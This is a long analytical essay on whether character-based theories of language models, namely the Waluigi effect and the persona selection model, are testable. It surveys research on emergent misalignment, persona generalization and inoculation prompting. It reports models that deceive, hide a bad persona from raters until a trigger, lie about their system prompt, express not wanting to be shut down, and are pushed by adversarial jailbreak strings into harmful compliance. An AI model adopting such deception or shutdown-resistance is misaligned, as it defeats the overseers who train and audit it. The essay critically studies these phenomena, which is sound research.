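The theory becomes hard to test when its defenders count good behavior as pretending. When the reader reported that ChatGPT had gone back to being a well-behaved assistant, someone replied by asking why Chad's refusal should be attributed to a luigi and not a *deceptive* waluigi. If a waluigi can refuse forbidden requests, then no return to good behavior contradicts the conjecture. The reader answered that sincere good behavior is a simpler explanation, and that nearly everything ChatGPT does looks like the behavior of a helpful assistant. The reader was about 90 percent confident that Chad wasn't deceptive, but had no observation that could settle the question.

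In a similar exchange, a commenter objected that villains in stories often turn out to be good. Captain Renault in *Casablanca* seems corrupt and then helps the heroes. Nardo agreed that the blend would contain double agents, triple agents and so on, but guessed that they had little weight. Nardo also argued that a double agent is not a luigi, because it is still manipulative and will still give out forbidden information. An experimenter can test part of this by checking whether the reformed character gives out forbidden information, but the rest is as hard to refute as a double subversion.

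Nardo makes the same move when arguing that RLHF can't remove waluigis. The pretenders know that someone is watching, so they give the answers that raters like, and training keeps them along with the sincere characters. Commenters objected in two ways:

- A character that behaves perfectly and then rants about toaster ovens would get good ratings too, yet nobody expects RLHF to produce one. To show that training strengthens pretenders, Nardo would need to explain how they gain more from it than sincere characters do.
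- A pretender that sometimes slips gets a low rating each time. Training should therefore weaken all pretenders that slip, and weaken the careless ones most.

The second objection leaves only the pretenders that never slip during training, which are also the ones that no rater could ever detect.

Nardo also cited experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models with more RLHF more often expressed worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down. A commenter replied that these experiments mostly asked for single yes-or-no answers, so they could hardly show a character taking over a long conversation. The same models also became more agreeable and less Machiavellian with training, as intended, whereas a Waluigi effect should have had the opposite result.

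Another commenter proposed a physical mechanism for a disguised waluigi. Suppose part of the network produces good behavior when some internal quantity is positive and the opposite when it is negative. If the quantity is always positive during training, no rating ever corrects the negative case, and an unusual prompt might later trigger it. The commenter called this a concrete conjecture that might be false, and reported a first check on a small game-playing agent. The agent had an extra input, and when that input moved far from its value in training, the agent became incompetent. Someone objected that this didn't make the agent a waluigi, which would have to pursue the wrong goal well. Still, this version of the idea is testable even if the model's behavior looks perfect, because researchers can look for such a quantity inside the network.

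### The attractor argument in numbers

Nardo's argument for attractors contains a mistake that has nothing to do with disguises. Suppose the weights at the start of a conversation are 90 percent for the good character and 10 percent for a pretender. The good character is always polite. The pretender stays polite with probability 0.95 on each turn and, after one rude turn, stays rude for good. After *n* polite turns, Bayes' rule gives:

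P(good character) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ)

| Turns | P(good character), if all were polite | Share of all conversations that have turned | Chance that a polite one turns next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 0.31% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 0.003% |

Each polite turn is slight evidence against the pretender, so the longer a conversation stays polite, the less likely it is to stop being polite later. The share of conversations that have stopped being polite keeps rising as pretenders reveal themselves, but it can't exceed the pretender's initial probability of 10 percent, because a longer conversation doesn't create new pretenders. Blending the characters again on every turn gives the same results as choosing one at the start and keeping it.

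A commenter on Nardo's post made this objection, arguing that Nardo had assumed the conclusion by treating the sincere character as if it had no chance. Another commenter gave an example in which the luigi always prints "A" and the waluigi prints "A" or "B" with equal probability. If the two start equally likely, every "A" doubles the odds in favor of the luigi, and the chance of ever seeing a "B" approaches but never exceeds 50 percent. Nardo at first replied that the commenter might be right about the math, and later called the original argument "sloppy".

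Nardo's first reply also changed the theory. Nardo suggested that training would already have removed any waluigi that slips at random, so the remaining ones are fully deceptive and each waits for its own trigger phrase. In the calculation, this means replacing 0.95 with 1. The good character's probability then stays at 90 percent no matter how many polite turns go by, unless someone happens on a trigger phrase. Someone who started with 50 percent or 0.1 percent for the pretender would also have no reason to revise that estimate.

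Other commenters found a better way to rescue the conjecture. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, its context window, so the earliest turns of a long conversation drop out. The evidence against the pretender then stops accumulating. If the window in the example holds only the last 50 turns, the chance of turning rude never falls below about 0.04 percent per turn. A single rude turn still rules out the good character, and because the pretender then stays rude, the window always contains a rude turn from that point on. Every conversation eventually turns rude, though half take more than about 1,460 turns to do so. With a window of 10 turns, half turn rude within about 220.

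Nardo worked out a similar model in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a follow-up from later that month. In it, a luigi prints only friendly tokens, while a waluigi prints friendly tokens until its first unfriendly one, and only unfriendly ones after that. With a finite context window, this system always ends up unfriendly. But Nardo also noted that waluigis aren't the only states a model can get stuck in, or even the most likely. A model may also repeat "the dog and the dog and the dog" forever, an outcome that doesn't resemble a plot twist in a novel.

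The revised conjecture makes a new prediction, that reversals should come much sooner when the context window is short. But it doesn't explain the conversations that inspired it. One commenter said that waluigis seemed to appear too soon for the window's size to be the cause. Another, who had never seen one, suspected that people had cherry-picked the quick cases.

The rescue also requires the bad character to be permanent. As a commenter on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* pointed out, a language model always gives every possible token some probability above zero, so a waluigi can always switch back. Suppose that polite conversations turn rude at the 50-turn window's rate of 0.042 percent per turn, and that rude ones turn polite again at 2 percent per turn. In the long run, the share of time spent in the bad character is:

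0.042 ÷ (0.042 + 2) ≈ 2 percent

The bad character dominates only if models leave it less often than they enter it. An experimenter could measure both rates by counting switches in each direction, as long as the sample includes ordinary conversations as well as memorable ones. The experimenter would also have to count a polite reply as polite, even if it might be insincere.

### A formal model of the effect

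Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give the Waluigi effect a mathematical form. They treat a model as a combination of components, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The combination multiplies these probabilities together, after raising each one to the power of that component's weight:

P(outcome) = P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

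The weights β sum to one, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities do too. In this blend, all the components shape every word together. Nardo's attractor argument instead adds the characters' probabilities, and in that blend a single character may turn out to have produced all the text.

The main result is that when training or a prompt raises the weight of a "Luigi" component, but the model's overall behavior has to stay close to what it was, other changes must cancel most of Luigi's push. For example, if Luigi pushes the model's behavior by 10 units in its own direction and the limit allows a change of only 4, other changes have to push back by at least 6. An opposing "Waluigi" component can do this by gaining weight. Other components that favor the same outcomes as Luigi can also do it by losing weight, in which case Waluigi needn't grow.

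Lee and colleagues also describe a simpler case, in which Waluigi is the only component opposing Luigi and no other component loses weight. They conclude that Waluigi's weight must then rise if the limit on overall change is tight enough. But these conditions can't all hold at once. The weights always sum to one, so if Luigi's rises and no third component's falls, Waluigi's must fall. Luigi and Waluigi can both gain weight only if a third component loses it, such as one that neither favors nor opposes Luigi. This problem doesn't affect the general result.

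How far this result applies to real models depends on the limit. Assuming a limit is reasonable, because developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its earlier version during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is meant to change how the model behaves. If the limit allows all 10 units of Luigi's push, no opposing push is needed, and the result no longer implies that Waluigi grows.

The proof also doesn't establish Nardo's original claim. Waluigi's extra weight cancels part of Luigi's, so the model's ordinary behavior hardly changes. The opposite trait would become easier to elicit only if a prompt suppressed Luigi and left Waluigi in place, which is a further assumption. The proof doesn't address the attractor conjecture, because Lee and colleagues analyze a single step of text generation, not a whole conversation.

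Suppose a developer wants to make a bad outcome less likely but can change the model only by a fixed small amount. Lee and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, deliberately bringing out the Waluigi component and then suppressing it works better than strengthening Luigi alone. This advice could be tested by training one copy of a model each way, with the same limit on change, and comparing how often each misbehaves. It would be a risky prediction, because few people would expect bringing out the Waluigi first to give the better result. If it gave the worse result, though, a defender could still say that the model had never contained a suitable Waluigi. Lee and colleagues say their components need not match any persona or circuit that researchers could find in a trained model, so the developer would have to specify beforehand what counts as having brought one out.

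## The defence: character-based accounts as predictive theories

Defenders of character-based explanations can answer the charge of vagueness with a rule from the persona selection model (PSM) for predicting what training will do. When a developer trains a model to give output *y* to input *x*, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*. They then expect the Assistant to become more like that character, even in situations unrelated to the training example.

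### From a training example to a character

Under PSM, a base model contains many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example is evidence for the characters who would have produced it:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × P(*y*, if that character is answering *x*)

Nardo described the same kind of update for prompts, and PSM extends it to training.

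Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) private. The developer could train it to reply "I do not have a system prompt", or to reply that it can't disclose the contents. Both replies keep the prompt private, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, so they recommend the second.

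As an example with invented numbers, suppose an honest character starts with a weight of 95 percent and a dishonest one with 5 percent. If the honest character would deny having a system prompt 1 percent of the time and the dishonest one 60 percent, a single denial raises the dishonest character's weight to about 76 percent. If the honest character would openly decline 60 percent of the time and the dishonest one 30 percent, a single refusal lowers the dishonest character's weight from 5 percent to about 3 percent. Real training moves a model much less per example, but the directions would be the same.

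This is an advance prediction, because Marks and colleagues make it without reporting an experiment. Someone could test it by training one copy of a model on each reply and comparing how often the copies lie about other things. The prediction is also fairly risky, since anyone who thinks models learn narrow habits would expect no difference.

The weak point is the choice of character. If the developer's instructions told the Assistant to hide the prompt, the denial might suggest an obedient employee more than a liar. If the experiment found no difference, a defender could offer that explanation afterwards, unless the experimenter had decided beforehand which character each reply implied.

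### What would count against the model

Marks and colleagues would count it as evidence against PSM if an assistant behaved very differently from any real person, fictional character or other persona. They count behavior that resembles such characters as evidence for PSM, but admit that it is often difficult to judge whether a particular behavior supports the theory or counts against it.

One reason is the large number of available personas. A commenter noted that they include paperclip-maximizing machines, the Tooth Fairy and perhaps even automated weather stations. Another commenter suggested that ChatGPT-4o might be an exception, because its dealings with some users seemed parasitic in a way that might have no precedent in the training text. But manipulative companions are common in fiction, so a defender of character-based accounts could probably find a precedent.

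PSM also comes with explicit qualifications. The Assistant need not explain everything the system does or be the same in every context, and the model may drop the character altogether or play it badly. Each qualification is reasonable, but together they leave few outputs that would contradict the theory. For example, if a polite assistant insults someone, the conversation may have brought out a ruder Assistant, or the model may have dropped the character or played it badly.

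Resemblance to people is also weak evidence for character-based accounts when other theories predict it too. One commenter argued that any system trained on human text and selected for its usefulness to people would seem somewhat human. This objection applies well to Claude's general conversational manner, but less well to a case that Marks and colleagues describe. A Claude model running a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order in person and claimed to be wearing a blazer and tie, which nobody would select an assistant to do.

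Another commenter on Marks and colleagues raised the testability objection directly. The critic wrote that Marks and colleagues could have told an equally plausible story for most of the evidence if the results had come out the other way, so surprising predictions made in advance would be much more valuable. A co-author replied with an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance claiming that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is surely more likely to be living in the 19th century than someone who doesn't, and the co-author couldn't see how anyone would have presented the opposite result as a success for PSM. The critic imagined an obscure modern subculture that enjoys old bird names, but conceded that this was a stretch.

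They disagreed about emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model more malicious in general. The critic argued that most people who write insecure code are merely careless, so PSM could equally have implied that the model would stay harmless 99 percent of the time. The author answered that the model should be compared with itself before that training. If malicious answers rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the model is still harmless 99 percent of the time, but the rule has correctly predicted the direction of the change. This answer makes PSM easier to test, but the rule still doesn't predict the size of the change, and a direction alone is easy to guess.

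The author also said that finding no emergent misalignment would not have been strong evidence against PSM. This is consistent with counting the finding as evidence for PSM. Suppose the result had a probability of 0.3 under PSM and 0.03 under the rival accounts. Observing it would multiply the odds of PSM against its rivals by 10, while not observing it would reduce those odds only to about 0.72 (0.7 ÷ 0.97) of their earlier value. But nobody wrote down such probabilities in advance. The author described emergent misalignment as one of the things that led to a belief in personas, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes PSM as a response to a wave of experimental results. PSM therefore accommodates those results rather than predicting them.

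### Mistakes that no character would make

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviors that seem to contradict PSM. For example, some language models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or not known better. The line would suggest that the writer wasn't trying to portray the character only if it served some other purpose, such as sending readers a code in the digits. They think the models' mistakes have explanations of the first two kinds, which would be compatible with PSM.

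An experimenter could partly check this. If the underlying model doesn't know how to compare the numbers, it should make the mistake in every voice, including that of a mathematician in a novel. If only the Assistant makes it, ignorance can't be the cause. But that result is consistent with PSM too, because the model might be portraying an Assistant who is bad at decimals. The test could therefore explain the mistake, but it couldn't count against PSM. Schoolchildren who are new to decimals often make the same mistake, so it's not clear that this behavior is unlike a person's.

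A stranger case is Claude Haiku 4.5's response to "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" In its private reasoning, the model concluded that the sum was correct. It then answered that the sum was incorrect, reversed itself and apologized. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model holds conflicting beliefs that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it says "No" to such questions, perhaps because they tend to be tricks. They compare the model to an actor struggling with inconsistent stage directions.

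As a general reply, this only protects the theory, since anyone can explain a self-contradiction by supposing a separate belief behind each half. The suggestion about trick questions is more useful because it can be tested. If it is right, the model should answer "No" less often when the question comes from a six-year-old checking her homework. If "No" is just a habit triggered by the form of the question, it should be equally common whoever asks. A failed prediction would refute only this guess about the Assistant's beliefs, but a defender who had to keep inventing new pairs of beliefs would be pursuing what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

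The effect of apparently nonsensical strings is harder to explain by character. Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find strings that make models comply with harmful requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model expects the Assistant to be more obliging toward people who type broken code and stray words. They suggest that the strings exploit bugs in the network, which still portrays the Assistant, but badly. The search looked for strings that make a reply open with something like "Sure, here's", and after that opening the most plausible continuation is for the Assistant to comply.

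The claim about the opening words yields a good test. If an experimenter removes the string and supplies the compliant opening, the model should comply about as often as before. If the experimenter keeps the string but supplies the start of a refusal, the string should lose most of its effect. The claim about bugs only protects the theory from refutation unless someone specifies the bug, because any meaningless input that changes behavior could count as one. A commenter asked whether the string might instead persuade the character, by acting as a cue that the Assistant should give in to its desire to please. That explanation fits PSM just as well, even though it treats the string as something the character responds to rather than as a bug. Another commenter proposed a specific bug that researchers could look for. A network might store two concepts in overlapping ways if they never appear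 together in training, and a strange string could then activate one through the other.

### When the plot overrides the character

A character account also has difficulty when an Assistant with good intentions does harm. Marks and colleagues imagine novels about a corrupted helper or an unwitting sleeper agent, in which the harm comes from the plot. They call this *narrative agency*. They expect that some of the same methods would work for studying both plots and characters, because models learn both from their training text.

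Narrative agency makes PSM harder to refute. Suppose an Assistant that had passed every test of honesty began to lie late in a long conversation. This would count against the claim that its traits govern its behavior, but someone could attribute the lie to the plot. To be more than an excuse, that explanation would have to imply that the lie appears when a story reaches the turning point typical of such stories, and doesn't appear in equally long conversations about spreadsheets. Marks and colleagues present narrative agency as one way in which PSM could be incomplete, not as a way to explain away failures.

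They also show how a model could deceive people without any character telling a lie. For example, a model might be able to play both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know. The answers would be identical, so nobody could tell from the outputs alone which it had learned. A commenter suggested building a detector from a model's internal activity while the Assistant lies, then checking whether the detector also responds when the model switches characters.

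### The unfair coin

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. They wrote a user's message proposing a coin flip to decide whether the model would work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue it as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

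The researchers repeated this with every pairing of five tasks the model preferred and five it dispreferred, putting the preferred task under heads once and tails once, for a total of 50 inputs. Swapping the sides ensured that a general bias toward heads couldn't explain the result. The post-trained model gave substantially more probability to whichever outcome led to the preferred task, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50 percent.

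*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) explains why this is surprising. In standard post-training, developers train the model only on the Assistant's words, so they never directly teach it what users will say. If the Assistant were a character confined to its own turns, the coin should have stayed fair. The result is evidence against the strictest kind of character account, in which post-training changes only the Assistant.

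It is much less informative about the alternatives. Marks and colleagues show how each of these views can explain it:

| View | Explanation of the unfair coin |
|---|---|
| "Operating system": the network only runs the simulation and has no aims | The Assistant's traits leak into other voices |
| Narrative: the model simulates a whole story around the Assistant | The model expects events to go the way the Assistant would like |
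| "Shoggoth" (a fictional monster): the network has aims of its own behind the Assistant | The network has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's |

If all three views make an unfair coin about equally likely, the likelihood ratio between any two is about 1, so the result does little to favor one over another. One commenter nevertheless wrote that the experiment had objectively proved the existence of an "authorial voice" they had described in an earlier post. A more mundane explanation is that post-training taught the model to avoid harmful content everywhere. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue around it, the model always changed the subject.

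Variations on the experiment could separate these explanations. If the Assistant's traits carry over to the user, they should affect the user's choices more than coin flips, because even a kind, truthful user gets tails half the time. An experimenter could test this by comparing a user who flips a coin with one who picks a task. If the model predicts that events will suit the Assistant, the bias should also appear when an impersonal log reports the flip. If the bias comes from avoiding harmful content, it should vanish when both tasks are harmless and the Assistant merely prefers one.

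*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* extends the experiment to other models. In all six cases involving instruction-tuned models, a separate measure of the Assistant's own task preferences predicted which pairs of tasks produced the most bias, which links the bias to those preferences. But the most harmful tasks are probably both the ones the Assistant likes least and the ones a general aversion to harm would affect most, so such an aversion could still explain the bias.

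*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a fixed Assistant lies beneath every character that a model plays. The researchers trained probes, simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity, to predict one character's preferences, then applied them to another character. If the Assistant were beneath both, the predictions should have leaned toward its preferences. In all 30 pairings of characters other than the Assistant, they instead leaned toward the preferences of the character used to train the probe. This counts against a fixed Assistant beneath every character, though the Assistant could still have a weaker influence on the user's turns.

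### Truthful reviews of invented films

An older example concerns simulator theory more generally. The blog post *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes asking ChatGPT to review films that don't exist, in the voice of fictional characters known for their truthfulness. If ChatGPT simulates a truthful character such as Spock from *Star Trek*, one might expect him to reply that he has never heard of the film. Instead, ChatGPT wrote the reviews.

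The post argues that thinking of the model as a predictor of internet text would have worked better. People who haven't seen a film rarely answer questions about it, and people rarely ask about films that don't exist, so a confident review is the likely continuation. ChatGPT also refused to make up details about an imaginary website until the user asked it to compare the site with a second imaginary one. People online usually answer questions about how two websites compare.

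Readers quickly defended the simulator account. One suggested that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. Another took the request for a review to imply that Spock had watched it, and a third pointed out that nobody who asked for Spock's review of *Warp Drives for Dummies* would want to hear that he didn't know the book. These are sensible interpretations of the prompt, but the readers offered them after seeing the reviews. The text-prediction account was also offered after the reviews, and nobody had counted how often people online admit to not having seen a film.

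Comparing Spock with a habitual liar would be a better test. An experimenter could place both in our world, have a stranger ask each about an invented film, and measure how often each admits not knowing it. If the model simulates characters, Spock should admit it much more often. If the model follows the usual pattern of such exchanges regardless of who is speaking, the two rates should be similar.

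### Predictions with numbers in them

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, come closer to what PSM's critic asked for. They propose a related theory in which a default persona influences a model's behavior in every context, including when the model plays other roles. If so, a habit learned in a context close to the default should spread widely, while a habit learned in an unusual role should mostly stay in that role. They trained 120 models on habits such as mentioning goblins or flattering users, under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state.

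The greater this distance was, the more the habit stayed in its original context. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another, so distance accounted for roughly half of the variation in the first and a third in the second. The researchers then trained a model with a playful system prompt to respond as it would by default. When they later taught it to flatter under the playful prompt, the gap between its rate of flattery there and elsewhere was about 6 percentage points, compared with 26 without the earlier training. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 62 to 51 points.

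The theory could have failed these tests, but they don't show that characters are responsible. The distance compares the average internal activity that two prompts produce. Someone who thinks networks carry learned behavior over to similar inputs would expect the same correlation without mentioning personas.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, avoid the question by defining a persona as any consistent pattern of behavior that one can describe briefly. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often each model gave such answers in others. After a standard transformation that stretches rates near 0 and 100 percent, the rates in the training subject and another subject fell roughly on a straight line. Lines fitted to four models then predicted the fifth, explaining a median of 67 percent of the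 variation for unsafe answers and 94 percent for flattery. There were exceptions, such as one pairing of subjects in which one model's line had a slope of only 0.16 while the others' ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

PSM's rule does not predict one of their findings. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of a network on unsafe advice, the behavior generally spread less to other subjects than when they trained only the first three, even at the same rate of unsafe answers in the original subject. The training examples were identical, so they implied the same character, and the rule's predictions depend only on the examples. The finding doesn't contradict the rule, because the rule doesn't specify how far a trait should spread.

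Some claimed confirmations of PSM barely test it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotions as well as their post-trained versions do, and calls this "precisely PSM's prediction". But anyone who thinks language models learn about emotions from human writing would have predicted it too.

### Mental models that nobody needs to refute

Marks and colleagues claim less for PSM than some of their readers do. They call it a mental model they have found useful, and they are unsure how complete it is. Their open questions include what exactly a persona is and which kinds of learning PSM rules out.

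A more modest defence is that simulators, characters and plots may be ways of thinking up hypotheses, in which case people need not be able to refute each of these ideas separately. A reader of the post about invented films took roughly this position. Because people can redescribe nearly any output in terms of simulators, agents or text predictors, this reader suggested using each picture for inspiration and explanation, then spelling out what it means when serious analysis begins.

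The best argument for this position is that character-based accounts suggest testable hypotheses that hardly anyone would otherwise think of. For example, seeing training examples as evidence about a character gives researchers a reason to compare a model trained to deny having a system prompt with one trained to decline to reveal it. The prediction about that comparison can be wrong even if no experiment could refute the general view behind it. Lakatos, too, judged a research programme by its record over time and didn't expect scientists to abandon it after the first failed prediction.

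If PSM is a mental model that failed hypotheses don't count against, successful hypotheses can't support it either. Someone who chooses between simulators, agents and text predictors after reading an output also has as much freedom to fit the explanation to the output as someone who chooses a trope afterward.

If PSM is only a source of ideas, it can't support conclusions that depend on its being true. Marks and colleagues argue from PSM that dangerous behavior in AI systems will probably come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and that auditors will therefore be able to recognize it inside the models. An auditor who relied on this argument would need evidence that PSM is accurate. Researchers could gather such evidence by recording every hypothesis derived from PSM, including those that fail, and comparing its success rate with those of rival views. Marks and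 colleagues write that PSM didn't seem to become a weaker predictor during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they describe this as an intuitive impression.

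## Were surprising fine-tuning results predicted or explained afterwards?

Much of the evidence for character-based accounts comes from fine-tuning experiments, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Several had surprising results that PSM offers an explanation for. How much these results support PSM depends on when the explanation appeared and whether the people who proposed it already knew the results.

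### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of simple coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and expressed a desire to harm humans when asked questions unrelated to code. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

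*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected, but only 6 percent on 48 questions the team had registered beforehand. The lower figure is a better guide to how far the behavior spread, because the team could not pick those questions after seeing which ones drew misaligned answers.

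The experiment wasn't a test of any theory about characters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident and said little about its cause beyond a vague reference to a "malicious persona". Writers had described language models as simulators of characters since 2022, so someone could have predicted the result from that idea. But Marks and colleagues didn't publish their rule for making such predictions until a year after the result.

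The experiment's control is better evidence for a character account than the main result. Betley's team trained another model on the same insecure code, but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. If the code itself caused the misalignment, both models should have shown it. A character account implies a difference, because a person who writes flawed code for a class isn't malicious. Nobody seems to have published that prediction beforehand, but the control could have contradicted it.

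Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the main experiment on four models, with secure code as the control. A judge model scored the answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
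| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the score in every case, so the effect is real and fairly general. In the two Qwen models, fine-tuning on harmless code also lowered it, by 11 and 5 points, so some of their decline probably comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

The security-course control has been less reliable. When Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the same code with an educational purpose. If anything, this is the reverse of the original finding. The first training step did push the model toward misaligned answers slightly harder without the educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the push that both versions shared. A defender of the trope explanation could reply that a small model can't tell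 whether a teacher or a saboteur wrote the code. Researchers could check that by asking the model, before fine-tuning, what sort of person wrote each set of examples.

Comparing such rates between papers is risky. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

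### Did the Waluigi post foresee it?

The claim that Nardo foresaw emergent misalignment in a 2023 post has some basis. If opposite characters are as easy to specify as Nardo argued, a small amount of bad training might be enough to reverse the whole character, which is roughly what training on insecure code did.

But Nardo's predictions concern prompts, long conversations and models trained to have a desirable trait. A reader in 2023 could not have worked out from them whether training on 6,000 examples of bad code would turn the model into a villain or leave it a polite assistant who writes bad code. Anyone who credits the post with predicting the result is choosing the first outcome after seeing what happened.

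The argument that a good character can easily turn into its opposite suggests a further test. If a single switch causes the change, the character's conduct and self-description should change together. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. They then gave each version descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

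After training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports advice, the model chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 percent of trials. After training on insecure code, security advice or legal advice, it chose the aligned description every time. Yet all six versions behaved badly. When the researchers took the most harmful of ten answers to each question, the three versions that chose the aligned description gave a harmful answer to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the questions. When asked to pick its own answer from a pair, the insecure-code version chose correctly 97 percent of the time if that answer was mild, but only 14 percent if it was very harmful.

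In half the cases, conduct changed but self-description mostly didn't. The waluigi explanation could fit either kind of self-description, because a deceptive villain and an honest one both count as waluigis. PSM has a similar difficulty explaining why the model trained on insecure code claimed to be harmless while the one trained on bad medical advice called itself misaligned. A defender might say that insecure code implies a covert saboteur, who would claim to be harmless, but bad medical advice is also harm disguised as help. Weckauff and colleagues note that PSM doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

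### Forecasts made before training

Explaining one famous result is much easier than forecasting many unfamiliar ones. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote over 5,000 forecasting questions for *Alignment Forecasting*. Each asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular failure, such as deception or flattery. The researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, using 17 models and 32 datasets, and measured the failures with multiple-choice questions.

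Forecasters were scored by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure increased than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models, given a description of the task and 100 training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a balanced set of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 percent. Both models date from 2026 and had probably encountered emergent misalignment and its usual explanation in their training text, so knowing the explanation evidently isn't enough to forecast the next result.

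Chen and colleagues also built a forecasting system that scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not been fitted to. One language model writes a report on what is wrong with the dataset. Another uses the report to rate how coherently and deliberately the data push toward each failure, judging whether they show a trait that a model would adopt or only scattered noise. This is close to the question in PSM of what sort of character would give such answers. The forecasts rely almost entirely on the highest of these ratings across all the failures. The researchers justify that choice by citing the finding that a broad misaligned persona drives emergent misalignment.

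This is some of the best evidence that thinking about characters helps people predict results in advance, because the ratings existed before the system made its forecasts. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same ratings and two other statistics, its score rose to 0.785. But a plain rating of how harmful the data are might work just as well, in which case the results would not show that the idea of a persona helps. The forecasts are also about multiple-choice answers, which may not match what a model does in open conversation.

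### Changing what an example implies

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behavior to training prompts, so that the behavior no longer implies a bad character. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying teaches the child to bully.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful data with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tested them without it. The prompt almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behavior in each. The method also worked for harmless habits. A model trained on an even mixture of Spanish and French answers replied in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to only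 the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably replied in French.

When Tan and colleagues published their work on inoculation in October 2025, the outcome was partly known. Eight months earlier, Betley's experiment had found that presenting the insecure code as material for a security course had much the same effect, and Tan and colleagues say that inoculation explains why. Their tests of which prompts work were more informative. A prompt describing a model that puts subtle errors in its code prevented the broad misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo that mentioned writing code and not the errors didn't. The meaning of the prompt therefore matters, as a character account implies.

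Tan and colleagues draw on two explanations for this. One is that the prompt explains away the malice, since the model is only doing as it was told. The other is that the prompt makes the bad answers more likely from the start, so training has less to change. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites support for the second explanation from Wichers and colleagues, who found that prompts that bring out the unwanted trait more strongly also inoculate better. An experimenter could test the two explanations with a prompt that excuses the behavior without encouraging it, for instance by saying that reviewers will discard any dangerous advice. This prompt should protect the model if the first explanation is right and do little if the second is.

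Some results fit poorly with the idea that the prompt explains away malice. Inoculated models still became broadly misaligned when the researchers later gave them certain system prompts, including a short one about writing code. If the training had implied nothing bad about the Assistant, that prompt should have had no malice to bring out. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may instead have learned to show the trait only in response to a cue. Small changes in wording also mattered. Prompts that mentioned malice worked almost completely, while those that mentioned only being evil worked somewhat less well, though most readers would picture the same character from both.

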